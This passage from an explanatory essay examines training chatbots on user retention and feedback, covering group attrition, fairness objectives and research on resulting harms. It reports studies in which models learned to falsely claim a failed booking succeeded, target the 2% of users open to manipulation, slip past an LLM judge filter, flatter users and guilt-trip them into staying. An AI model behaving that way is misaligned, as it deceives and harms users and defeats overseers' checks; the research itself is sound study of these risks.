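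*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the responses raters compared and those the starting model tends to write. When the two match and the training method caps extreme rewards, the distortion is again proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers often collect comparisons on a model's own responses, so this case is more relevant to them. Both papers analyze worst cases, and neither shows that an actual assistant loses most of the welfare it could provide.

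### Whether outcomes measure strength of preference

Retention can reveal a difference that comparisons by different people would miss, however many were collected. Suppose that each person in the population with the special response has a chance of returning equal to 20% plus 20 percentage points times their utility. A chatbot that always gave the special response would retain 20.95% of users, and one that gave another response would retain 20.19%. A test with about 44,000 users per arm would detect this difference.

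This works because the chance of returning rises linearly with utility, so versions with higher average retention also have higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues discuss a voting model with the same property, in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to its utility to them, so the number of votes estimates total utility. Comparisons lose this information because their probabilities follow an S-shaped curve.

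Retention probably follows an S-shaped curve as well, and it has a ceiling because each user can be lost only once. Someone who leaves because the chatbot gave dangerous advice about a medicine counts the same as someone who leaves out of boredom. Retention therefore measures strong preferences better than a vote does, but only up to the point where the person leaves.

Retention also measures only what users notice. A student who never hears about the Pell Grant has no reason to blame the chatbot, and may come back every week for essay tips. The shoppers misled by Liang and colleagues' chatbot were satisfied before they saw what they had bought. Conversely, a small annoyance at the start of every conversation can drive away many people without doing them much harm. Unlike votes, outcomes contain information about strength of preference, but they measure it by how much something affects the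 decision to return.

The way a company turns outcomes into training labels also affects how it combines users' preferences. If it compares two versions by their retention rates and marks the better one as preferred, it has already averaged over users, so a large loss for a few can outweigh a small gain for many. The 2023 proposal for training on A/B tests works this way. If the company instead pools one choice from each annotator, as Meta does for its chatbot characters, it gets the Borda count.

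### When badly served groups leave

So far the population has stayed the same. But users who leave stop supplying data, and a company usually trains the next model on the users who remain. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this as a loop. Let $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ be the number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $R_k$ the average loss that the current model causes them, $\nu(R_k)$ the share who stay, and $b_k$ the number of newcomers. Then

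$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

After each round, the company retrains the model to minimise the average loss of its current users.

One of their examples has two groups with opposite wishes. To make it concrete, suppose a chatbot has a single setting for tone, from −1 (formal) to +1 (playful). Each user's loss is the squared distance between the chatbot's tone and the extreme the user prefers, and a user with loss $R$ stays with probability $e^{-R}$. If the groups are the same size, a tone of 0 minimizes the average loss. Every user then has a loss of 1, and about 37% of each group stays.

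This balance is unstable. Near it, any difference in size between the groups grows by about 10% per round. Suppose 1,000 newcomers of each kind arrive every round, and a publicity campaign has left the chatbot with 1,740 playful users and 1,424 formal ones. The company moves the tone slightly towards playful, so more formal users leave, and the next average is more playful still. After 15 rounds the figures have changed as follows:

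| | At the start | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Playful users' share of the total | 55% | 69% |
| Playful users who stay | 44% | 68% |
| Formal users who stay | 30% | 15% |
| All users who stay | 38% | 52% |

The company sees retention rise from 38% to 52%, and each retraining is a correct response to its users at the time. But the company can't tell from the average that half of the newcomers wanted a different product.

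Training directly on retention would strengthen the loop if satisfaction affects retention through a logistic curve. When a group's chance of returning falls from 30% to 15%, each member's weight falls from 0.21 to 0.13, so the group loses influence both because it has fewer members and because each member has less weight. Testing on newcomers, as Chai did, offers some protection, since a random sample of newcomers still contains both kinds of user. This protection ends once formal users hear that the chatbot isn't for them and stop signing up.

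Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea with people. They built text predictors from 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and standard American English in five proportions. They then asked crowd workers to type out tweets in one of the two dialects with a predictor's help, rate their satisfaction and say whether they would keep using it. They used 1,000 such responses to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. With ordinary training, about 70% of the minority-dialect users stayed. The experiment supports the link between a model's training mix and people's willingness to use it. But the workers were copying assigned tweets, and the changes in group size were only simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how fast groups would leave a real product.

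### Reporting effects by group

The simplest remedy is to break down the results of every A/B test by group. This would work well in the opening example if the company knew which users belonged to the 5%. Detecting a fall in their retention from 20% to 10% takes only about 200 of them per arm, so a test with 4,000 users per arm would be enough.

Smaller effects are much harder to find, because a group that makes up 5% of users supplies only 5% of the sample. In a test with 630,000 users per arm and 20% retention, the sample-size formula gives these limits:

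| Group's share of users | Members per arm | Smallest drop detected in 80% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 630,000 | 0.2 points |
| 5% | 31,500 | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 6,300 | 2 points |
| 0.1% | 630 | 6 points |

An update could therefore reduce retention by a quarter in a group that makes up one in a thousand users without the test reliably showing it. The company would need more than 12 million users per arm to detect a drop of 0.2 points in a group that makes up 5% of users.

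Checking many groups makes this worse. With 100 groups, about five will show a significant change by chance. The company can require stronger evidence for each group, but it would need about 2.4 times as many users to keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%.

The company must also know which groups to check. Pinterest already tracked how active its users were, so it was able to find that its penalty on quickly closed pins was hurting less active users. A chatbot company may not know its users' income, disability or first language, and may have good reasons not to ask.

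Siththaranjan and colleagues found a way to detect disagreement in ratings without knowing who disagrees. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. They trained it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels to distinguish them. The responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained it on each kind of rating alone. A low figure suggests that the pooled data mix different standards. A developer can also choose responses by the low end of their predicted range. With ordinary training, the reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one for 25% of attack prompts. Using the low end with one version of the method reduced this to 13%, but also lowered accuracy at judging helpfulness by two percentage points.

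Retention data don't allow the same check if they record only once whether each user returned. A 20% return rate could mean that every user has a one-in-five chance of returning, or that a fifth of users always return and the rest never do. The company needs several weeks of return data for each user to tell these apart.

### Separate policies and personalisation

If groups want different things, a company can give them different models. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, divides the research on diverse users by goal. Some methods try to present the range of views people hold, some adapt the model to a stated perspective, and some try to match how often a population gives each answer. Adapting to a perspective is closest to what a chatbot company would want for retention. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large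 Language Models* (2026) lists reward models fitted to individuals and methods that learn a group's preferences from a few examples.

In the tone example, two models would solve the problem. Formal users would get a formal chatbot and playful users a playful one, and nobody would have a reason to leave. But real users belong to several groups at once, such as students, night-time users and Spanish speakers. With $K$ overlapping groups there can be up to $2^K$ combinations, and training a separate model for each would leave most models with very little data.

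In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid this with one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. Their algorithm keeps one recommendation for each group and mixes those of all the user's groups. Each comparison then updates the recommendations for all of the rater's groups. They prove that, measured against the best single policy for each group, their policy does nearly as well for that group as the limit found by Gölz and colleagues allows. If the members of a group agree on a favourite response, the result can be close to perfect. The error depends on the number of comparisons from the group, so a group one tenth as large needs ten times as much data overall for the same accuracy.

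The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For each group, they divided the satisfaction from its best fixed mix of coffees by the satisfaction from the policy, so a lower ratio is better. Averaged over the tests, the ratio for the worst-served group was 1.28 when Nash learning trained one policy for everyone, 1.08 with the group-based policy, and 1.12 with coffees served at random. Training on the whole population raised average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups, and the worst-off group would have been better served with no training. The researchers had chosen the groups partly because their tastes differed, so the gain would be smaller for groups chosen without looking at the data.

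Personalising on retention would need far more data than personalising on comparisons. A policy for 5% of users learns from a twentieth of the outcomes, so its measured retention is about 4.5 times as noisy. Kuaishou, with its enormous traffic, trained separate policies for only two groups. Asking people what they want would be quicker, but *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) criticises interactive methods for taking too much of users' time. It proposes drawing out value profiles of different populations from a pre-trained model, which may already contain them. These profiles could give a company a reasonable starting point for each group, but it would still have to check them against what the group's members do.

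Personalisation also lets a model single out the users who are easiest to exploit, which a model that treats everyone alike can't do. In one simulation, a model learned to manipulate only the 2% of users on whom manipulation worked.

### Training for the worst-off group

A company that has to serve everyone with one model can change what it maximises. A worst-group objective ignores the average and tries to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

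$$\min_\theta\,\max_k R_k(\theta)$$

In the tone example, this approach keeps the chatbot's tone at 0 whatever the size of the groups, so neither group drives the other out. But if the company adopted it only after 15 rounds, moving the tone back to 0 would reduce retention among current users from 52% to 37%.

Hashimoto and colleagues designed a version that doesn't need to know the groups. It minimises

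$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]$$

where $\ell$ is one user's loss and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Users with a loss below the threshold $\eta$ don't count, and those far above it count heavily. If the company knows how small the smallest group might be, it can choose $\eta$ so that the method limits the loss of every group at least that large. In the dialect experiment, the method raised the share of minority-dialect users who stayed from about 70% to 85%, and their median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Users of the majority dialect were only slightly less satisfied.

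The method doesn't carry over directly to retention. If the loss is 1 for a user who leaves and 0 for one who returns, everyone who left has the same loss, whatever their group. Giving them all more weight produces the same ranking of models as the ordinary average. The company would first have to predict each user's chance of returning and treat a low chance as a high loss, and the protection would depend on how accurate those predictions were. The method also can't distinguish a badly served minority from people deliberately feeding the system bad data, since both have high losses.

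Some groups have low retention for harmless reasons. People who open a chatbot once a year to ask about a tax form will rarely return within seven days, however good the answer was. A company that maximised the lowest group's retention would devote its training to these users and gain almost nothing. Brodkey and colleagues object to a related method, group robust preference optimisation, because it reduces the largest loss of any group rather than the gap between each group's result and its own best possible result. A better model may help a group with a moderate loss the most. Comparing each group with its own best possible result avoids this problem, but the company then has to estimate that result.

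Noise can also make one group look worse off than the others when it isn't. If 100 groups of 6,300 users each all have a true retention rate of 20%, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 1.3 percentage points below the average. Training on a worst-group objective would then optimize the model for whichever group's measured rate was lowest that week by chance.

### Floors

A company can also keep the average as its goal but limit how badly any group may do. In the opening example, it could require that no group lose more than one point of retention. It could meet this limit by giving the new version to a random tenth of each group. The smaller group would then lose one point instead of ten, and the average gain would shrink from 0.45 points to 0.045. If the company can identify the smaller group's members and leave them on the old version, the average gain would be 0.95 points.

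Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor works like extra weight. Let $U_n$ be the welfare of person or group $n$, $w_n$ its ordinary weight in the average and $b_n$ its floor. The best policy that respects all the floors also maximises

$$\sum_n (w_n+\eta_n)\,U_n$$

for some extra weights $\eta_n\ge 0$, which are zero for everyone who would be above the floor anyway. In the example where both groups share the new version, the smaller group's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.095. At that weight its loss exactly balances the larger group's gain. Unlike a worst-group objective, the rule leaves the average alone as long as nobody falls too far.

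A calculation for 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses shows the effect of floors. Without a floor, both ordinary preference training and the policy with the highest average welfare would have left some of these people worse off than if the model had picked responses at random. A floor removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the reduction. The calculation describes each person's preferences with 15 features of the responses, so it misses any harm that those features don't capture.

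Setting a minimum for each group works better with outcomes than with ratings. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximise the utility of a target population subject to a minimum for a protected group, and learn both groups' utilities from comparisons. But comparisons show only the differences between responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a rule that the group must score at least 5 has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point. The company can instead require an improvement over the starting model. A retention rate has a natural zero, and a rule that no group's rate may fall by more than half a percentage point is easy to understand.

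Such a rule requires evidence that any drop is small. Finding no significant drop isn't enough, because small groups rarely show significant changes of any kind. If an update has no effect on a group with 20% retention, the company needs about 79,000 members of that group per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of half a percentage point. If the group makes up 1% of users, each arm needs nearly 8 million users.

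## What a model learns when only the outcome is scored

Training on retention reinforces whatever makes users more likely to return, whether for good or bad reasons. Suppose an office worker regularly asks a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas. If the chatbot explains how the formulas work, the worker soon needs less help and has a 15% chance of returning within a week. If it supplies each formula without explanation, the chance is 25%. Training on retention will teach the chatbot to explain less, although nobody at the company chose that and the worker might object.

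A response that changes what people believe, want or can do for themselves also changes how likely they are to return, and the policy gradient rewards it the same way it rewards a correct answer.

### Singling out the users who can be manipulated

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of where this can lead. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models, who then gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, using KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. They repeated this with the updated model and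 new users until the feedback stopped improving.

The conversations covered four kinds of situation, with 128,000 different openings. The simulated users rewarded things that some real users might plausibly reward:

| Situation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it and give practical advice |
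| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Going ahead, which the simulation made enjoyable | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

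Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though it could arise only through random variation in a model that mostly behaved well. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first situation with a population in which only 2% of users did. The other 98% gave better feedback for sound advice. The background descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users and gave the others proper advice, because treating the two groups differently was the only way to get good feedback from both. It still learned to do this when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

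The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The second was to have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. They tried filters based on a general instruction, a list of written principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking situation, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel, which the judge was less likely to detect. In the therapy and political situations, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones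 that passed.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed after training, and with only 2% of users vulnerable they didn't change at all, presumably because the test questions don't indicate that the user is vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the model much safer. Reading the model's written reasoning was also an unreliable way to detect the problem, since the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

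Evidence from real users is less direct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might be weakening people's own judgement, for example by confirming that others were persecuting them or by writing whole personal messages that they seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. Users also gave higher approval to conversations with more of these signs. This correlation doesn't show that training on approval caused the behaviour, but it does suggest that some real users give the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues simulated.

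### What changes when the signal is a cohort outcome

Williams and colleagues trained on feedback about conversations in which the model replied only once or twice, so the model could easily learn which replies earned approval. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further. Retention is measured later and reflects more replies, so it is a weaker training signal for both manipulation and good answers.

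The signal may still be strong enough to detect. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and encouraging their harmful wishes raises their chance of returning from 20% to 30%. Telling these rates apart takes about 300 vulnerable users whom the chatbot encourages and 300 whom it doesn't. If it encourages half of the vulnerable users at random, the records of 30,000 users are enough. If a safety-trained chatbot encourages only one in a hundred of them, the company needs the records of about 830,000 users, which a service with 1.26 million users collects in a week.

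A company that sees only one average for each model version is less likely to produce such a policy, because some version must first develop the behaviour for another reason. But once a version has it, the company has a reason to keep it, because targeting the 2% raises overall retention by 0.2 points, which a test with 630,000 users per arm would usually detect as an improvement. Training on thumbs ratings could produce the behaviour, and a launch decision based on usage could then preserve it. This may have happened with ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

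Reporting results by group wouldn't expose the harm either. The vulnerable users' retention has risen by half, so they look like the group the update served best. A floor on each group's retention protects people whom the product drives away, but not those who come back because the chatbot has manipulated them.

### Winning over buyers, voters and readers

A company that sells through language models may care more about sales than about returning users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about real news articles. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, compared two versions of each text. The researchers trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred.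 In a second variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's written comments.

The results below are for the second variant. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had not changed the text's appeal. GPT-4o judged whether each text misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
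|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

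The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but these numbers come from different training methods, so the trade-off looks more regular than it was. The method that gave the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% and 5.7% figures are relative increases in rare events. If each rate covers one text for each of the 1,024 test items, misrepresentation in sales rose by only three or four texts per model, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media is too large to dismiss that way, while Llama's decrease there is borderline. The study gives good evidence that training for appeal can increase falsehood, but it doesn't establish that falsehood rises by a consistent amount for a given gain in appeal.

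The audience also had no way to punish a lie, because the simulated customers read the pitches without the product description and nobody had to use the product. In a check, human participants chose the trained Llama's pitches 56.2% of the time, but they also judged only the text. Returns and complaints would penalise some lies, as happened when Liang and colleagues let evaluators see how a purchase had turned out.

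### Provoking another reply

In a chat, a model can keep someone's attention without deceiving them. Pang, Roller and colleagues studied this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot sent to real users. They trained small models to predict how a user would react to a message. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the system chose the one with the best predicted reaction.

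They wanted to use the length of the remaining conversation as one of these signals, but no model could predict it with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the credit assignment problem again, since one message has little influence on how many more will follow. They turned instead to signals that were easier to predict, including whether the user replied and whether their next message was joyful.

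| Replies chosen for | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal (original chatbot) | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Getting any reply | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Getting a joyful reply of five words or more | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

People often answer a message because it annoyed them. Human judges liked the replies chosen to get any response about as much as the original ones, so the extra provocation did not improve quality. They clearly preferred the replies chosen for joy. A language model classified the replies, probably about 200 per row, judging by the rounding. With so few, the rise in controversial replies could be due to chance, but the fall in controversial replies under the joy signal and the increase in questions are more convincing.

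A signal based on pleasure has its own side effects. Meta's assistant, which was trained on heart reactions, developed a habit of saying goodbye. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights on the heart reward effectively limited the problem. That works when the developers have already noticed the habit.

### Changing the people who give the score

A model can also raise its score by changing its users, rather than exploiting the preferences they already have. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. Besides learning to predict better, the recommender can make its audience more predictable, for instance by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess.

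A system can have an incentive like this without learning to act on it. If training scores only the next click, the system gets no credit for changing its future audience. Krueger and colleagues show that a second layer of selection can reveal the incentive. In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is always zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a program that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 2 per round. A program that always guesses slightly above 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25, because the worse guess adds 0.25 to the error but makes the second number perfectly predictable.

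Under ordinary training, which corrects each guess separately, a program learns the honest answer. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The programs were compared after several rounds, so this selection could favour those that had made their own task easier, and it often did. In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made readers' interests drift earlier and further.

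A chatbot company has both layers if it trains on ratings of single responses and then keeps the version with the best retention. Training on the ratings may give the model no incentive to change its users, but selecting for retention does. Krueger and colleagues propose moving the competing programs between environments, so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. This removed the incentive in the simple tests but worked badly in the simulated news service. For a chatbot, it would mean giving each user a different version at every visit, and the company could no longer measure how a month with one version affects people.

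If a model can change what people want, it is also unclear whose wishes it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write the person's state of mind at step $t$ as $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system that maximises satisfaction as people feel it at each moment maximises

$$r_1(\theta_1)+r_2(\theta_2)+\dots+r_H(\theta_H)$$

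where $r_t(\theta_t)$ is the score that the person, in state of mind $\theta_t$, gives to what happens at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into someone who enjoys them, and each later one scores +100. Over $H$ steps the total is $100(H-2)$. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, the system should convert him whenever there are more than two steps.

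Judging everything by Bob's original preferences avoids this result, but if he was a conspiracy theorist from the start, the system would keep him one. A therapy chatbot built on this principle could reinforce the thinking that brought a client to therapy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward undesirable influence, while others are so cautious that doing nothing is the best action in many situations.

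Retention on day 30 depends on what the person wants on day 30, after a month of conversations with the chatbot. Bob's early dislike doesn't lower the system's score if he stays until his tastes change. Measuring over a longer period therefore gives users more time to discover bad advice, but it also gives the chatbot more time to change what they regard as bad.

### Whether disappointed users leave

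The best argument for training on retention is that flattery and deception eventually backfire, because disappointed users leave. The slow loss of users after Bing and Facebook lowered the quality of their results supports this. The argument is convincing where the user is certain to discover the truth. Someone who arrives at the airport without a ticket will probably stop using the chatbot that claimed to have booked it, so training on monthly retention would penalise that lie. It would be much less likely to penalise the subtler behaviour of talking the user out of the trip.

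In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o chat with six popular companion apps, including Chai, and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app tried to delay the exit, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something interesting to come. The audit doesn't show why the apps do this. Rewarding a model for continued conversation would encourage it, but a chatbot could also have learned it from clingy characters in fiction.

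In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. The replies also made participants more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the reply sounded needy or coercive. Training on conversation length would reinforce these replies, but training on retention might not, if people acted on those intentions.

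Dependence is a harder case, because a dependent user may be dissatisfied and still return. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking" and randomly assigned people to the different settings. A relationship-seeking model claimed feelings and experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

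At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. After 20 sessions, the difference had fallen to 4 points, which fits the argument that people tire of superficial charm. But the warmer versions made people an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. People rated the two kinds of chatbot equally helpful, and their emotional and social health after a month was practically the same. Even so, the warmer chatbot would score higher on retention if attachment brings people back.

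Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant's trends. About 23% liked their chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it. About a quarter of people would fit this description if both trends were random, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the overall figure. There was one extra case for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

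Attachment and engagement were both highest with a moderately warm chatbot, while the warmest version put people off. Training on either measure would therefore produce a similar personality. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level of warmth.

The appeal of flattery may fade more slowly than that of warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew over time, whereas it declined in Kirk and colleagues'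 trial. They also had stronger intentions to follow the advice. They showed no sign of growing disappointment, though three weeks may be too short for the consequences of a bad decision to appear.

People in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose other styles to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

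Neither of these trials measured retention, because participants had agreed to return on a schedule. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84% of participants with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between styles, but they received a bonus for doing so. Stated intentions and sadness at parting are only proxies for returning. A direct test would let people stop whenever they liked, then compare who came back with how everyone, including those who had left, was doing some months later.

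The evidence so far suggests that retention penalizes failures that users notice and blame on the chatbot. It doesn't reliably penalize harmful advice that feels good, especially if the harm is slow or affects other parts of the user's life. Zhu and colleagues were therefore sensible to check their mental-health chatbot separately for sycophancy.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked at the people who use chatbots most. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more emotionally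 dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start.

The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more and see friends less. The randomised comparison gives little support to the causal explanation. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, but *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Less than two extra minutes a day is a small difference, though, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

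*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to analyse over three million real conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way. A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the conversations with signs of emotional involvement, although their survey answers differed only slightly from other users'. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined a more extreme group, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This is also a correlation, but a model trained on conversation length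 would learn from such correlations.

How much these users influence training depends on the outcome a company chooses. Suppose 1% of users become so attached to a new version that they spend two more hours a day with it, and their chance of returning within a week rises from 95% to 99%. If the average user spends 10 minutes a day, average time rises by 1.2 minutes, or 12%, which would look like a great success. Retention rises by only 0.04 percentage points, too little for a test with 630,000 users per arm to detect reliably. Favoring return visits over time spent, as OpenAI does, therefore removes much of the reward for getting heavy users to use a chatbot even more, but still rewards making an undecided user dependent.

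## Who answers for a response that nobody approved

Suppose a user tells the invented chatbot about a plan to leave a steady job and sell candles. The chatbot praises the plan, and the user loses a year's savings. The user asks the company who decided that the chatbot should answer like that. If the company trained it on ratings, it can look for raters who favoured such answers. If it trained on return visits, it may find only that people who got such answers tended to come back.

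### What each signal leaves on file

A paid rating leaves a record of the response, the rater, the verdict, and the guideline the rater was supposed to follow. The company can search its training data for responses that raters preferred and that praise weak business plans, then show them to a second rater. If the guideline required honest advice, the first verdict was a mistake and the company can reverse it, but if it required encouragement, whoever wrote the guideline is at fault.

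Training on user-level outcomes leaves a record of each conversation and whether the user returned. Nobody can appeal against the label, because it records what the user did rather than someone's judgment of the response. If the user came back, the label is correct even if the advice was terrible. Training on a model-level average leaves a record of only the model version and a number, such as 20.2%.

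| | Per-response rating | User-level outcome | Model-level average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On file | Response, rater, guideline, verdict | Conversation, return or no return | Version, retention rate |
| Who judged the response | The rater | Nobody | Nobody |
| Grounds for contesting the label | It breaks the guideline, or other raters disagree | A counting error | A counting error or chance |
| Remedy for a bad response | Reverse similar verdicts and retrain | Add another signal or a rule | Add a rule or replace the version |

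Training on population outcomes also makes a chatbot's behaviour harder to explain. If a journalist asks why the chatbot ends most of its replies with a question, a company that trained it on ratings can point to the guideline it gave raters or ask them what they liked. A company that trained it on return visits can report only that users returned more often when replies ended with questions. Its data don't show whether people found the questions helpful or just felt rude leaving them unanswered.

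Tracing the candle advice to its origin is even harder. The policy gradient gives all 20 replies in a conversation the same credit, so the logs will contain many conversations in which an update reinforced unearned praise along with the other replies. If the company uses a model-level average, it can trace the advice only to a version of the model, and two versions may differ in their data, reward weights and instructions at once.

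Reversing a single rating out of tens of thousands would hardly change a model either, but a company can correct a whole class of mistaken ratings. If 500 comparisons rewarded unearned praise, a reviewer could recheck them all in 25 hours at three minutes each. Return records contain no such class of mistaken labels, so the company has to add something to counteract them, such as a penalty for flattery.

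### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this problem is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew a few days later. Engineers had built many candidates with slightly different recipes. According to a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, they kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety and tested those on users. The candidate known as HH stood out, partly because users were more likely to return to it daily.

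HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on predicted thumbs. If thumbs have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering reply's advantage is

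$$2w-(1-w)=3w-1$$

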